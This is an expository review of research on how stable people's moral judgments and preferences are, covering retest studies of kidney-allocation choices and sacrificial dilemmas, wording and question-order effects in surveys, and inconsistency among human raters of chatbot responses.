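A model of this kind can fit the data well and still mislead. Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976), in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, applied one to the number of articles that 240 chemists published in each of four years, as counted in a citation index. The fit was excellent, but the estimated reliability was only about 0.64, which would mean that clerical mistakes made up over a third of the variation. Yet one year's counts agreed closely with those from a second index, which suggests that such mistakes were less common than the model implied.

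Their explanation was that each chemist had a fairly steady propensity to publish, and that yearly output varied around it. The index had a reliability of about 0.94 as a measure of what a chemist published that year, but only 0.64 as a measure of the propensity. The original model had counted real changes in output as measurement error.

Zaller and Feldman's teacher, who wanted more spending in May and cuts in June, may have reported both views accurately. If the teacher's views vary around a long-run average, the three-wave method will count each month's departure from that average as error, even though the teacher meant both answers. Its reliability estimate therefore reflects how much of an answer lasts more than how much of it is sincere.

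The method can't settle the dispute between Converse and Achen either. If 40% of people have fixed views, evenly divided between two sides, and 60% answer by coin flip each time, all three correlations will be 0.4, and Heise's formula will yield perfect stability even though 60% of people have no opinion.

When researchers ask the same people the same question three times, they can use Converse's check on whether changes last by seeing if the third answers are closer to the second than to the first. Kiley and Vaisey's *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* compared lasting change with fluctuation around a settled view on 183 General Social Survey questions about attitudes and behaviour. The results were mixed, but they fitted settled views better.

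### Comparing models of a person's choices

All these methods require people to answer the same question again. Keswani and colleagues also measured what they call model stability, which uses a person's answers to different questions. They fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 choices in a session, predicting which patient the person would pick from the patients' characteristics. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs and calculated:

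model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa uses the same correction. If the two models agree on 80% of pairs and each picks the left-hand patient half the time, chance agreement is 50% and model stability is 0.6.

This measure can reveal changes that a few repeated questions miss. A volunteer might choose by years of life gained on Monday and by number of dependents on Friday. If one patient in each repeated pair is ahead on both counts, the volunteer will give the same answers on both days and look stable. But the models for the two days would predict different choices for every pair in which one patient has more dependents and the other would gain more years. Conversely, a person who weighs everything the same way each day can look unstable if the repeated pairs are close calls for them. Of the 404 people in the study, 49 were in the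 steadier half on repeated questions but not on model stability, and 55 were in the steadier half on model stability but not on repeated questions.

The main weakness is that 60 choices determine a model only roughly. Boerstler and colleagues checked this by simulating a person who followed one fixed set of rules without error. Even this person's models from different sessions agreed on only about 89% of pairs on average. Real participants' models agreed on about 80%, so roughly half of the disagreement would have appeared even if nobody's preferences had changed. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't remove this problem, so a study also needs a simulated comparison.

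### Groups and individuals

To find out whether wording matters, researchers often use a between-subject test, in which they randomly give half the participants one version of a question and the other half another version. Suppose 53% choose Patient A when asked who "should" get the kidney, and 45% when asked whom they "would" give it to. If the groups are large enough, the wording has shifted the result by eight points.

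The test doesn't show how many people would have changed their answer if they had been given both versions. It could be as few as 8%, all switching in the same direction, or as many as 98%, with 53% switching from A to B and 45% from B to A. Both patterns produce the same totals. Alwin makes the general point that this kind of experiment detects biases that shift a whole group but reveals little about how much individual answers vary.

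A within-subject test gives the same people both versions of a question, so it shows who changed their answer. Some people would have changed their answer even if the wording had stayed the same, so a good design randomly assigns some participants to see the same version twice. If 20% switch when the wording changes and 15% switch when it doesn't, the new wording accounts for about five of the 20 percentage points. People in a within-subject test may also notice the change of wording and try to be consistent, which a between-subject test avoids.

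### Memory, fatigue and dropout

People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes their opinions look steadier than they are. Alwin reports that reliability estimates tend to be higher when interviews are closer together. The three-wave method doesn't solve this, since it assumes errors in different waves are unrelated. Changing the layout, as Boerstler and colleagues did, makes repeated questions harder to recognise. A longer gap also helps, but it leaves more time for real change. In the General Social Survey's reinterviews of 1973 and 1974, the second interview came about 47 days after the first and the third about a month later.

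Being interviewed can change what people think or how they answer. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence that taking part once affected people's later answers to at least some questions. Researchers can separate this effect from changes in society by comparing returning participants with new ones interviewed at the same time.

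A tired person may click carelessly, which lowers stability, or fall back on one simple rule, which raises it. Check questions with an obvious answer catch some carelessness. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, for example, people gave pairs of identical responses the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. But a person can pass every such check and still have no settled opinion on the harder questions.

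Studies that question the same people repeatedly also lose participants. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in Keswani and colleagues' study, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. If careless or uninterested people are more likely to drop out, those who remain will look more stable than the group that signed up. Comparing the first-session answers of those who left and those who stayed would show whether they differed at the start, but not how stable the dropouts' answers would have been.

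### Consistent answers to the wrong question

Suppose a company asks people which of two chatbot responses is more helpful to someone who has just lost their job. One response explains how to claim benefits, and the other is comforting. Half the participants take "helpful" to mean informative and choose the first, while half take it to mean supportive and choose the second. A month later everyone gives the same answer again, so the switching rate is zero and kappa is 1. All of them might agree about which response is more informative and which is more supportive, even though their answers make the group look divided over what it values.

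This is a failure of measurement invariance, the requirement that a question measure the same thing in different groups of people. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect it. Alwin similarly distinguishes reliability, how well a question measures something, from validity, what it measures. Translation adds to the risk. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* cites reliabilities of 0.68 to 0.74 for a life-satisfaction question in four countries, but similar figures don't prove that "satisfied" means the same thing in each.

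Researchers can look for such differences by asking several questions about the same quality. If people from two groups give similar answers to most of them but differ sharply on one, that question probably means something different to each group. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. Researchers can also interview people about how they understood the question. If the company found that people had read "helpful" in two ways, it could ask about information and support separately. If people understood the word the same way and still disagreed, Ghafouri and colleagues think it may be appropriate to give different users different responses.

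## How often do people change their answer when the same moral question returns?

Most people give the same answer when a moral question returns a few days later, but the number who change depends largely on the case. When people choose which patient should get a kidney, hardly anyone switches if one patient has almost everything in their favour, but two answers from the same person differ about one time in five if the case is close.

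### Sacrificing one person to save others

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave people six dilemmas about causing one person's death to save several others. In one, poisonous gas is leaking into a room with five workers, and a visitor can divert it into a room with one. In another, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five people. Participants, nearly all of them British, rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning neither. They rated the same dilemmas twice more, at intervals of six to eight days. The researchers changed the characters' names after the first round so that fewer people would recognise the stories. The analysis covered 288 people in the first two rounds and 241 in the third.

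After the first week, 49% of ratings had changed and 14% had crossed from one side of the scale to the other. These reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points out of a possible 6. Another 11% moved to or from the neutral midpoint. People were a little steadier between the second and third rounds, when the share of reversals fell to 12% and the average correlation between a person's ratings rose from 0.66 to 0.74.

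Reversals in the first week ranged from 8% for the surgeon case to 20% for the gas leak. Yet the surgeon case had a below-average correlation of 0.61, probably because most people condemn killing the patient, and correlations tend to be lower when people's answers differ little.

The reversals were spread across many participants. Across the six dilemmas, 46% of participants never reversed, 33% did so once, 16% twice and 5% more often. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on each dilemma, the shares would be similar, at about 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%. Researchers who use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian (roughly, willing to sacrifice one person to save more) would therefore give about one person in seven a different label a week later. Averaging over several dilemmas reduces this problem because many of the chance influences cancel out.

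Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong think the results should also worry moral philosophers, who often test theories against verdicts on particular cases. If a person gives opposite verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances a week apart, without having learned anything new, the verdicts can't both be correct, and the person seems to have little reason to trust either. Professional ethicists may be more consistent than the public, but this study did not include them.

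### Why the verdicts changed

These dilemmas are meant to be difficult, so people's answers to them might be unusually unstable. To check, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their correlation of 0.66 with earlier results for other moral questionnaires. In one of these, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with general statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its retest correlations were 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and 0.46 to 0.75 in another. Two measures of moral reasoning had correlations of 0.44 and 0.72. The correlation for the dilemmas is in the middle of this range.

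This comparison between dilemmas and questionnaires is loose, because the studies used different scales and left different gaps between rounds. Questionnaire scores also combine several answers, which makes them more reliable than a rating of one dilemma. A single answer to a dilemma may even be more stable than a single answer to a general statement. A 2017 study by Helzer and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.66 for sacrificial dilemmas, but it correlated each person's average over five yes-or-no answers, so the two figures match partly by coincidence.

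Greater confidence the second time could have led people to give stronger ratings, but it can't explain why anyone changed sides. It doesn't fit the smaller changes either, since only 45% of the ratings that moved but stayed on the same side became more extreme.

Few of the reversals seem to have come from people thinking the dilemmas over and changing their minds for good reasons. Nearly half said that they had thought about or discussed at least one of the stories outside the study, but only 16% said that this had changed their mind, and these people accounted for 19% of the reversals. Tests of open-minded and reflective thinking barely predicted who would change. The odds of reversing on a dilemma were almost five times as high for people who had already reversed on it once. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take this as a sign that the changes generally didn't last, whereas reasoned changes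 would.

The last argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose a person's views never change, but each time they are asked, they say yes with probability 0.7 and no with probability 0.3. They are as likely to switch from yes to no as from no to yes, so after a switch, the chance that they switch back next time is 50%, whatever the two probabilities are. In the study, 12% of ratings reversed between the second and third rounds. Combined with the fivefold odds, this implies that about a third of the people who had reversed once did so again. The estimate is rough, because the odds come from a statistical model that also adjusts for differences between people and dilemmas. But a third is less than 50%, which suggests that some of the changes lasted at least a week, whether or not people could say why.

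### Easy choices and close calls

People answer much more consistently when it is obvious which patient should get the kidney. The larger of the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues included three pairs of patients meant to be easy to choose between and three meant to be hard. In one easy pair, Patient A would gain 20 years of life and Patient B only 5. Patient A also had two dependents, had waited longer and was a normal weight, while B's only advantage was being able to work more hours after the transplant. People gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs, compared with 86% to 88% on the hard ones. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

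Stability and switching are different measures, so the 86% stability here does not imply a 14% switching rate like the one in the dilemmas. Allowing for how much participants varied, two answers from the same person to a hard kidney pair would differ roughly 20% of the time. This rate may be higher than 14% partly because the kidney form had no neutral option.

The two patients in the easy pair above differed on all five characteristics, as they did in the hard pairs, so the number of differences doesn't explain why people changed their answers more often on hard pairs. Nor did people change their answers because they rushed. In the pair described at the start, with the underweight and the obese patient, they took an average of 13.7 seconds when they went against their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it.

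Stability did depend on how close the two patients were in the participant's own view. A pair that divides the public can still be easy for someone who cares only about dependents. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight they gave to every characteristic, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. On the hard pairs, participants' answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer, with a correlation of 0.43 between gap and stability.

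This is partly circular, because the researchers estimated the weights partly from answers to the repeated pairs. Someone who wavers between two patients will end up with similar scores for them simply because they wavered. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating weights only from pairs that appeared once, and they too found that people were less stable on closer calls. With their method, though, every pair will look like a close call for a person who clicks at random, because that person will seem to give little weight to anything. Boerstler and colleagues had guarded against this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size. Because each study avoids the other's main problem, the link between closeness and instability is fairly secure. It also fits the chatbot comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people repeated strong preferences more often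 than slight ones.

It is hard to learn a person's values from their choices because a single answer is least dependable in close cases, and only close cases show where the person draws the line. If one patient is ahead on nearly everything, a volunteer's choice doesn't show how many years of life the volunteer thinks a dependent is worth.

Boerstler and colleagues also found that models of one person's choices on different days agreed 80% of the time, while models of different people's choices agreed 73% of the time. This seven-point gap must understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the daily models were based on at most 60 choices each, while those for different people drew on up to 600.

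### Differences between people

The larger kidney study by Keswani and colleagues began with 1,410 people, of whom 404 provided at least three usable sessions. The patients differed on up to eight characteristics, including past crimes and the chance that their body would reject the organ. Seven characteristics favoured one patient and one favoured the other in the two easiest repeated pairs, while the split was four to four in the two hardest. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair.

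The paper's text defines response stability as the share of answers that deviate from a person's usual answer, but its formula counts the answers that match. Only the formula fits the stated range of 50% to 100%. An instability of 6% to 20% therefore means that people gave their usual answer 80% to 94% of the time, broadly in line with the smaller study.

People who considered more characteristics were less stable. People who took longer to decide were also less stable, but to a lesser extent. To see whether people were unstable in different ways, the researchers divided participants into four groups by splitting them at the median on both response stability and model stability.

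| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | How they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Used few characteristics and relied more and more on the most important one |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Used more characteristics at first, then narrowed down in the same way |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Used many characteristics throughout, with similar weights each time |
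| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Used the most characteristics and kept changing how much each one counted |

The median split puts half of the participants in the less steady category on each measure, however consistent everyone was. The groups are useful mainly for showing that the same amount of switching can have different sources. The 55 people in the third row seem to have had a fairly constant approach that produced many close decisions. Those in the last row may have been judging each case afresh or answering carelessly, and they did decide faster than those in the third row.

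These differences matter to developers who want AI systems to predict people's choices. Keswani and colleagues trained several kinds of model and compared error rates for the least steady group (the last row) and the steadiest (the first). A small neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group. The gap was only 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together, but that model had higher error rates for all four groups.

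Some of this extra error is unavoidable. If a person gives their usual answer 80% of the time, even the best possible prediction would be wrong the other 20% of the time. But random switching alone shouldn't make predictions worse as time passes. For the least steady group, models trained on one session became less accurate over later choices in three of the four sessions tested. Across all participants, models from sessions further apart also agreed slightly less with each other. So there was probably some gradual change in addition to the random switching, although growing carelessness could have had a similar effect.

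### Ratings used to train chatbots

AI developers rarely check whether the people who rate their models' responses would give the same ratings again. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a search of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology. Only 56 reported a test-retest check.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. The first, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot responses. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored, and in 136 of those pairs (20%) the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This is not quite a retest, because the prompt and response were both identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In the rest, the person was usually scoring a different response to the same prompt, and may have had good reason to score it differently.

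Ghafouri and colleagues also required the responses to come from the same AI model, which left the 44 cases they classified, including the "Hello" exchange scored 10, 50 and 100. The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of these cases. This percentage can't be generalized to all ratings in PRISM, because the researchers picked these 44 for having inconsistent scores. If people had scored 440 identical exchanges twice and been inconsistent on 44 of them, the same 25 cases would be less than 6% of the total. Some of the consistent scores might also come from people with no opinion, which this method can't detect.

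Eighteen of those 44 exchanges were small talk, such as greetings and thanks, and the researchers classed all of them as non-attitudes. Another seven non-attitudes concerned factual questions. The researchers classed none of the four inconsistencies on value-laden subjects as a non-attitude. This is partly a result of their method, because they considered the subject when classifying. Even so, the cases give little reason to think that people lack opinions on moral questions.

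In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), people in the United States rated how harmful various prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues report that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

Nobody in this dataset rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead measured consistency by comparing how widely a person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with how widely random selections of that person's ratings varied. A rater who sees a great difference between mild and serious invasions of privacy can therefore look inconsistent. A strict rater who scores everything on the theme near 100 will look very consistent, which may be part of the reason the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average.

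To test the effect of inconsistency on majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at a time from the full group, from its more consistent half and from its less consistent half. The verdict differed from the full group's for 17 prompts when they used only the more consistent half, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Some of those changes would happen with any two groups, because a majority of five is easily overturned when opinion on a prompt is evenly divided. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many were due to inconsistency. The result shows that the choice of raters can alter the verdict, but not that people changed their minds about a fifth of the prompts.

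### Broad values over years

Some surveys ask people what matters to them in general, not how they would judge a specific case. Many use a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which sorts people's aims into ten basic values, including benevolence (caring for people close to you), universalism (concern for all people and for nature), security and power.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed Dutch adults from 2008 to 2020. When people answered again after one to three years, their earlier and later scores correlated at about 0.53, averaged over nine of the values. Between 2008 and 2020, the correlation was 0.44. Most of the drop from a perfect correlation had therefore appeared within one to three years, and the remaining years added little.

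We would expect this pattern if people's values change slowly but each survey measures them imprecisely. If reliability is constant and drift is steady, the two figures imply a reliability of about 0.55 and a correlation of about 0.8 between people's underlying values in 2008 and in 2020. This is only a rough calculation from averages, but low reliability would not be surprising. In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) found that four of Schwartz's values, including security and self-direction, had to be measured with only one or two questions each from the Dutch panel.

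Values also seem to settle with age. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* used German surveys that followed people from 1990, when they were 21 on average. The correlations between one survey and the next were about 0.5 in early adulthood. By the participants' mid to late forties, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.72 for the three groups of values concerned with openness to change, tradition and order, and personal success.

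These figures don't prove that broad values are steadier than judgments about particular cases. A correlation of 0.53 after a year or more can't be compared directly with 0.66 after a week, and the dilemma study lasted only a few weeks. But there are good reasons to expect broad values to be steadier. Value scores often average several answers, which reduces error, and a person can rate both family and long life as "very important" without having to choose between them.

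A small shift in how much weight someone gives to different considerations changes their answer only when the case is close, and it may never show up in a general survey of values. Suppose a volunteer thinks one dependent is worth 8 extra years of life on some days and 12 on others. They must choose between Patient A, who has a dependent, and Patient B, who would gain 10 more years of life than A. They will choose B on the days they value a dependent at 8 years, and A on the days they value one at 12. If B would gain 20 more years, they will choose B every time.

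General terms can also hide changes in people's views. Someone may call fairness very important at 30 and again at 50, but mean equal shares the first time and reward for effort the second.

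## How much do the wording and order of questions change the answers?

Most small changes to a question move a survey's result by a few percentage points or not at all. Some move it by 20 points or more, and those are the ones textbooks describe. Pollsters usually look for such effects with a between-subject test called a split-ballot experiment.

### "Forbid" and "not allow"

In 1941 Donald Rugg published an experiment on free speech. He asked half the participants whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should "forbid" them. Kathy Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, reports that 75% would not allow the speeches but only 54% would forbid them. If the two halves held similar views, at least 21% of people would have answered no to both questions.

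Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, adds that "allow" may suggest approval as well as permission, and that people without strong opinions may not want to endorse either option. Someone who mildly dislikes such speeches can answer no to both questions without contradiction. In that case the questions aren't quite equivalent, and the gap in the results doesn't mean that anyone's preferences are incoherent.

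Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested "forbid" against "not allow" again in the 1970s, and other researchers did so in West Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. In a US survey in 1989, 32% of people said the law should not allow marriages between black and white people, while 19% said it should forbid them. But in the same year's survey, 35% would not allow a speech by an admitted communist and 34% would forbid it. Holleman (1999), in *Wording Effects in Survey Research*, pooled the experiments since 1940 and found that the choice of verb had a large effect on average, but that the effect varied hugely between questions. Part of the variation depended on how complex the issue was, which suggests that the verb matters more when people's attitudes are weak.

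### Agreeing, abstaining and picking from a list

Schuman and Presser also had people agree or disagree with one of two opposite statements about crime. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reports that 59.6% agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions. When the statement said that social conditions were more to blame, only 43.2% disagreed, so as many as 57% agreed. Either view could therefore get a majority, depending on which statement people were given.

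Psychologists call this tendency to agree acquiescence. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, it is stronger among people who are less educated or less informed, and when an interviewer is present. People may agree partly out of politeness and partly because they have no ready opinion. Asking them to choose between the two statements avoids the problem, but a project that collects votes on one statement at a time, as Huang and colleagues did, can't do this.

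People will also give opinions on things they have never heard of. When Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that hardly anyone knew of, 30% of people expressed a view. Adding a "no opinion" option cut this to 10% or less. In other experiments, they first asked people whether they had an opinion, which typically raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 points. People seem to feel pressure to pick one of the options they are given, so explicitly letting them say they have no opinion removes many answers that don't reflect a real view. But Kalton and Schuman note that, among people who did give an opinion, the split was usually about the same with or without the extra option.

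A middle option attracts people who would otherwise have taken a side. Offering one raised neutral answers by 10 to 20 points in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 in another. In the first series, the middle option drew proportionately from both sides, so the balance between them stayed the same. In two of three experiments in the second series, the balance changed.

A list of possible answers also reminds people of things they might not have mentioned. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Of those who chose from a list of five issues, 58% picked the economy, compared with only 35% of those who answered in their own words. Of the voters who answered without a list, 43% named something that wasn't among the five, compared with 8% of those who heard the list.

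Some changes of wording add information, so the shifts they cause are not framing effects. In January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question mentioned that thousands of American troops might be killed or wounded. The shift in a 2005 experiment on assisted dying is closer to a framing effect: 51% favoured giving terminally ill patients the means to end their lives, but 44% were in favour when the question described this as helping them commit suicide.

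### Earlier questions

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one, even when the wording of both stays the same. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) describes the first four experiments in this table, and Pew Research Center ran the other two.

| Question | Asked first | Asked second | Question before it |
|---|---|---|---|
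| Should the US admit communist reporters? (1948) | 37% yes | 73% yes | Should a communist country admit American reporters? |
| Should businesses be able to give money to political campaigns? (1947) | 14% yes | 24% yes | Should labour unions? |
| Should labour unions be able to give money to political campaigns? (1947) | 23% yes | 16% yes | Should businesses? |
| Should abortion be legal for a married woman who wants no more children? (1979) | 61% yes | 48% yes | Should it be legal if the baby may well have a serious defect? |
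| Are you satisfied with how things are going in the country? (2008) | 78% dissatisfied | 88% dissatisfied | Do you approve of President Bush's performance? |
| Should Republican leaders work with Obama? (2008) | 66% yes | 81% yes | Should Democratic leaders work with Republicans? |

The usual explanation for the first three rows is a norm of even-handedness. An American who has just said that Russia should admit American reporters will find it awkward to say that America should keep Russian ones out. Stark and colleagues argue that question order has this effect only if people believe in treating both sides alike, favour one side, and don't think of the comparison until the second question. They repeated the campaign-money experiment between 2013 and 2015. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where people favoured one side, support for business contributions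 was about 4 to 6 points higher when that question came second. In Germany, Norway and Sweden, where people viewed unions and businesses similarly, the order made no significant difference.

The abortion result is harder to explain. One proposal is that people avoid repeating themselves. After answering a question about birth defects, they assume the next question is about a woman with some other reason, and they find her case weaker. But when researchers asked people to explain their answers about the married woman, none mentioned birth defects. Another proposal is perceptual contrast, in which a reason seems less compelling after a more compelling one, just as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one.

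Both explanations depend on people considering a birth defect a much better reason than the married woman's. But in Denmark, over 90% of people accepted each reason when it came first, and support for the married woman was about 10 points lower when her case came second. The same happened in Norway. Elsewhere, the effect ranged from about 20 points in two German samples to none in Japan. After four decades, the effect is well established, but its cause remains uncertain. Kalton and Schuman reported early signs that the effect disappeared when unrelated questions separated the two.

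The order of the options also affects answers. People who read a list tend to pick items near the top, perhaps because they stop at the first acceptable one. People who hear a list over the telephone tend to pick items near the end, which they remember best. These effects are often tiny. In four experiments with simple questions read aloud, putting an option first raised its share by only about two percentage points.

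### How typical the large effects are

Famous experiments are a poor guide to how much wording and order usually matter, because researchers had more reason to publish surprising results. Chen, MacInnis and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by reporting 110 experiments on the wording and order of questions about climate change, in surveys of random samples of American adults. Of 144 tests, 31 (22%) found a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about seven. After a correction for the number of tests, only 7% to 9% remained significant, and most of the effects were small. Climate change is a familiar subject, though, and wording and order may affect answers more on subjects where people have weaker views.

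Survey researchers also guard against wording effects by relying on comparisons more than totals. If a new wording adds ten points to support among both graduates and non-graduates, the gap between them stays the same. Stark and colleagues found strong support in their data for the assumption that groups are affected equally, but Kalton and Schuman list several cases in which it failed. In the crime experiment, for example, the choice of statement changed how opinions varied with education. Even when the assumption holds, it doesn't help someone who needs the total, such as an organisation that adopts a rule only if enough people support it.

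### 200 saved or 400 dead

Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known framing experiment in 1981. They told people that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and that officials had to choose between two programmes. One group chose between these:

- Programme A: 200 people will be saved.
- Programme B: there is a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will be.

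Another group chose between these:

- Programme C: 400 people will die.
- Programme D: there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will.

Programmes A and C appear to be the same, as do B and D, but 72% of the first group chose the certain outcome, compared with 22% of the second.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and that each extra life makes less difference than the one before. People tend to start from 600 deaths when they read "saved" and from none when they read "die". Suppose the size of an outcome's value to someone grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people is then worth 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the certain option is better. But losing 400 people has a value of −20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600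 has a value of −16.3, so the gamble is better.

In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 36 groups totaling more than 6,000 people. They found the effect again, at a little over half its original size.

A more basic objection is that the two descriptions may not mean the same thing. A listener may reasonably take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". Programme A would then be better than B, which saves 200 on average. But if "400 people will die" means "at least 400", programme C is worse than D. Someone who hears the numbers this way and chooses A and D picks the programme that saves more lives both times.

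David Mandel tested this idea in experiments published in 2014. The framing effect disappeared when he wrote that "exactly" 200 would be saved or "exactly" 400 would die, and it returned when he wrote "at least". He also found that most people read the original numbers as "at least", and the size of the effect depended heavily on how they read them. In an earlier study by Anton Kühberger, framing effects also vanished when the problems described the outcomes more fully.

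In 2016, however, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin told participants that saving 200 of the 600 meant that the other 400 would die, and quizzed them to check that they understood. Those who interpreted the options correctly still showed a strong framing effect, so ambiguity seems to account for only part of it. Kahneman and Tversky had also found that the effect persisted when the same people answered both versions within a few minutes. When the researchers pointed out the contradiction, people were typically puzzled. They wanted to be consistent, but still preferred the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other.

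### Moral dilemmas

In the 1990s the psychologists Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill tested a similar change of wording on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Half the participants read that throwing the switch would "result in the death" of the one person, and that doing nothing would result in the death of the five. The other half read that throwing the switch would result in the five "being saved", and that doing nothing would save the one. People agreed more readily with options that mentioned saving. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an informal review of such experiments, describes the effects as quite large in both samples, of 361 and 60 people. Ambiguous numbers are a less likely explanation here, because participants had already read who would live and who would die in each case.

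The order of dilemmas can also change people's answers. Many experiments pair the switch case with one in which the only way to save the five is to push someone into the trolley's path. People who judge the push first tend to condemn it, and then judge the switch more harshly than they otherwise would. Judging the switch first does much less to make the push seem acceptable. The review calls this a ratchet, because an earlier case can make later judgments stricter but not more lenient. One possible reason is that people who have just condemned one killing feel they must condemn a similar one, while people who have accepted the switch can still find something objectionable in the push.

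According to the review, question order has little effect on judgments people feel sure about and more on borderline cases. That matches the kidney studies, in which people changed their answers mostly when the choice was close. Many of the order experiments were small, including one that compared eight people with nine, and the pattern of results suggests that some studies with weaker findings were never published. The review's author still thinks the effect is probably real.

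Order and wording also affect the answers of professional philosophers, who know these cases well and think about consistency for a living. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman compared 324 philosophers with 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities, and found that the order of the cases affected the philosophers at least as much as the others. In 2015 they tested philosophers on trolley cases and a version of the disease problem, and again found substantial effects of order and wording. Making people wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on those issues or had held a stable opinion before the study.

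### How many moral judgments change

In 2016 Joanna Demaree-Cotton reviewed experiments on moral framing and estimated that framing changes roughly one judgment in five. In 2021 McDonald, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues pooled 146 experiments, with nearly 50,000 participants, that described the same options in positive or negative terms. The average difference between people given each wording was 0.5 standard deviations. Correcting for unpublished studies reduced this to 0.22. If opinion on an act is evenly divided overall, a difference of 0.5 corresponds to about 60% approval with one wording and 40% with the other, and a difference of 0.22 to about 54% and 46%.

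More people may change their answers than these group figures suggest. In the disease problem, the share choosing the certain outcome differed by 50 percentage points between the two versions. If everyone had answered both, between 50% and 94% could have switched and produced the same totals. An estimate of one judgment in five is therefore a minimum if it rests on differences between groups.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, make this criticism of earlier work on moral framing. They tested four types of framing effect by giving the same people different versions of moral questions, and concluded that their results strengthened the case that some moral judgments, though not all, are unreliable. Some of the changes in people's answers in such a study may be ordinary inconsistency, like the 14% of reversals in the same researchers' later retest.

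### Attitudes to AI

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds that more Americans are negative than positive about AI in all of them, but the size of the gap depends greatly on the question. In a Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of nearly six to one, while 37% took a middle option. In a Quinnipiac poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the opposite, a ratio of less than two to one. The middle option could explain this difference by itself only if most of the people who chose it would otherwise have given the positive answer. The wording could also contribute, because a person can be uneasy about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm.

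These surveys questioned different people in different months and were not an experiment, so wording may not explain all of the difference between their results. Trends are also hard to interpret when the wording changes. When Pew first asked its question in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by only about two to one. But that version referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained that these learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Concern probably grew over those five years, but part of the change could come from the new wording. Pew could measure the effect of the wording by giving each version to a random half of its next sample.

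In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) randomised the order in which each person saw three blocks of questions, on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Across these blocks, 14,239 people in seven countries each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in December 2025. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

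People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, and this gap did not depend significantly on the order of the blocks. Order did significantly affect the preference for government over technology firms, which was 4 points stronger in the second block people saw than in the first, and 3 points stronger in the third. The preference for international rules was also about 3 points stronger in the third block.

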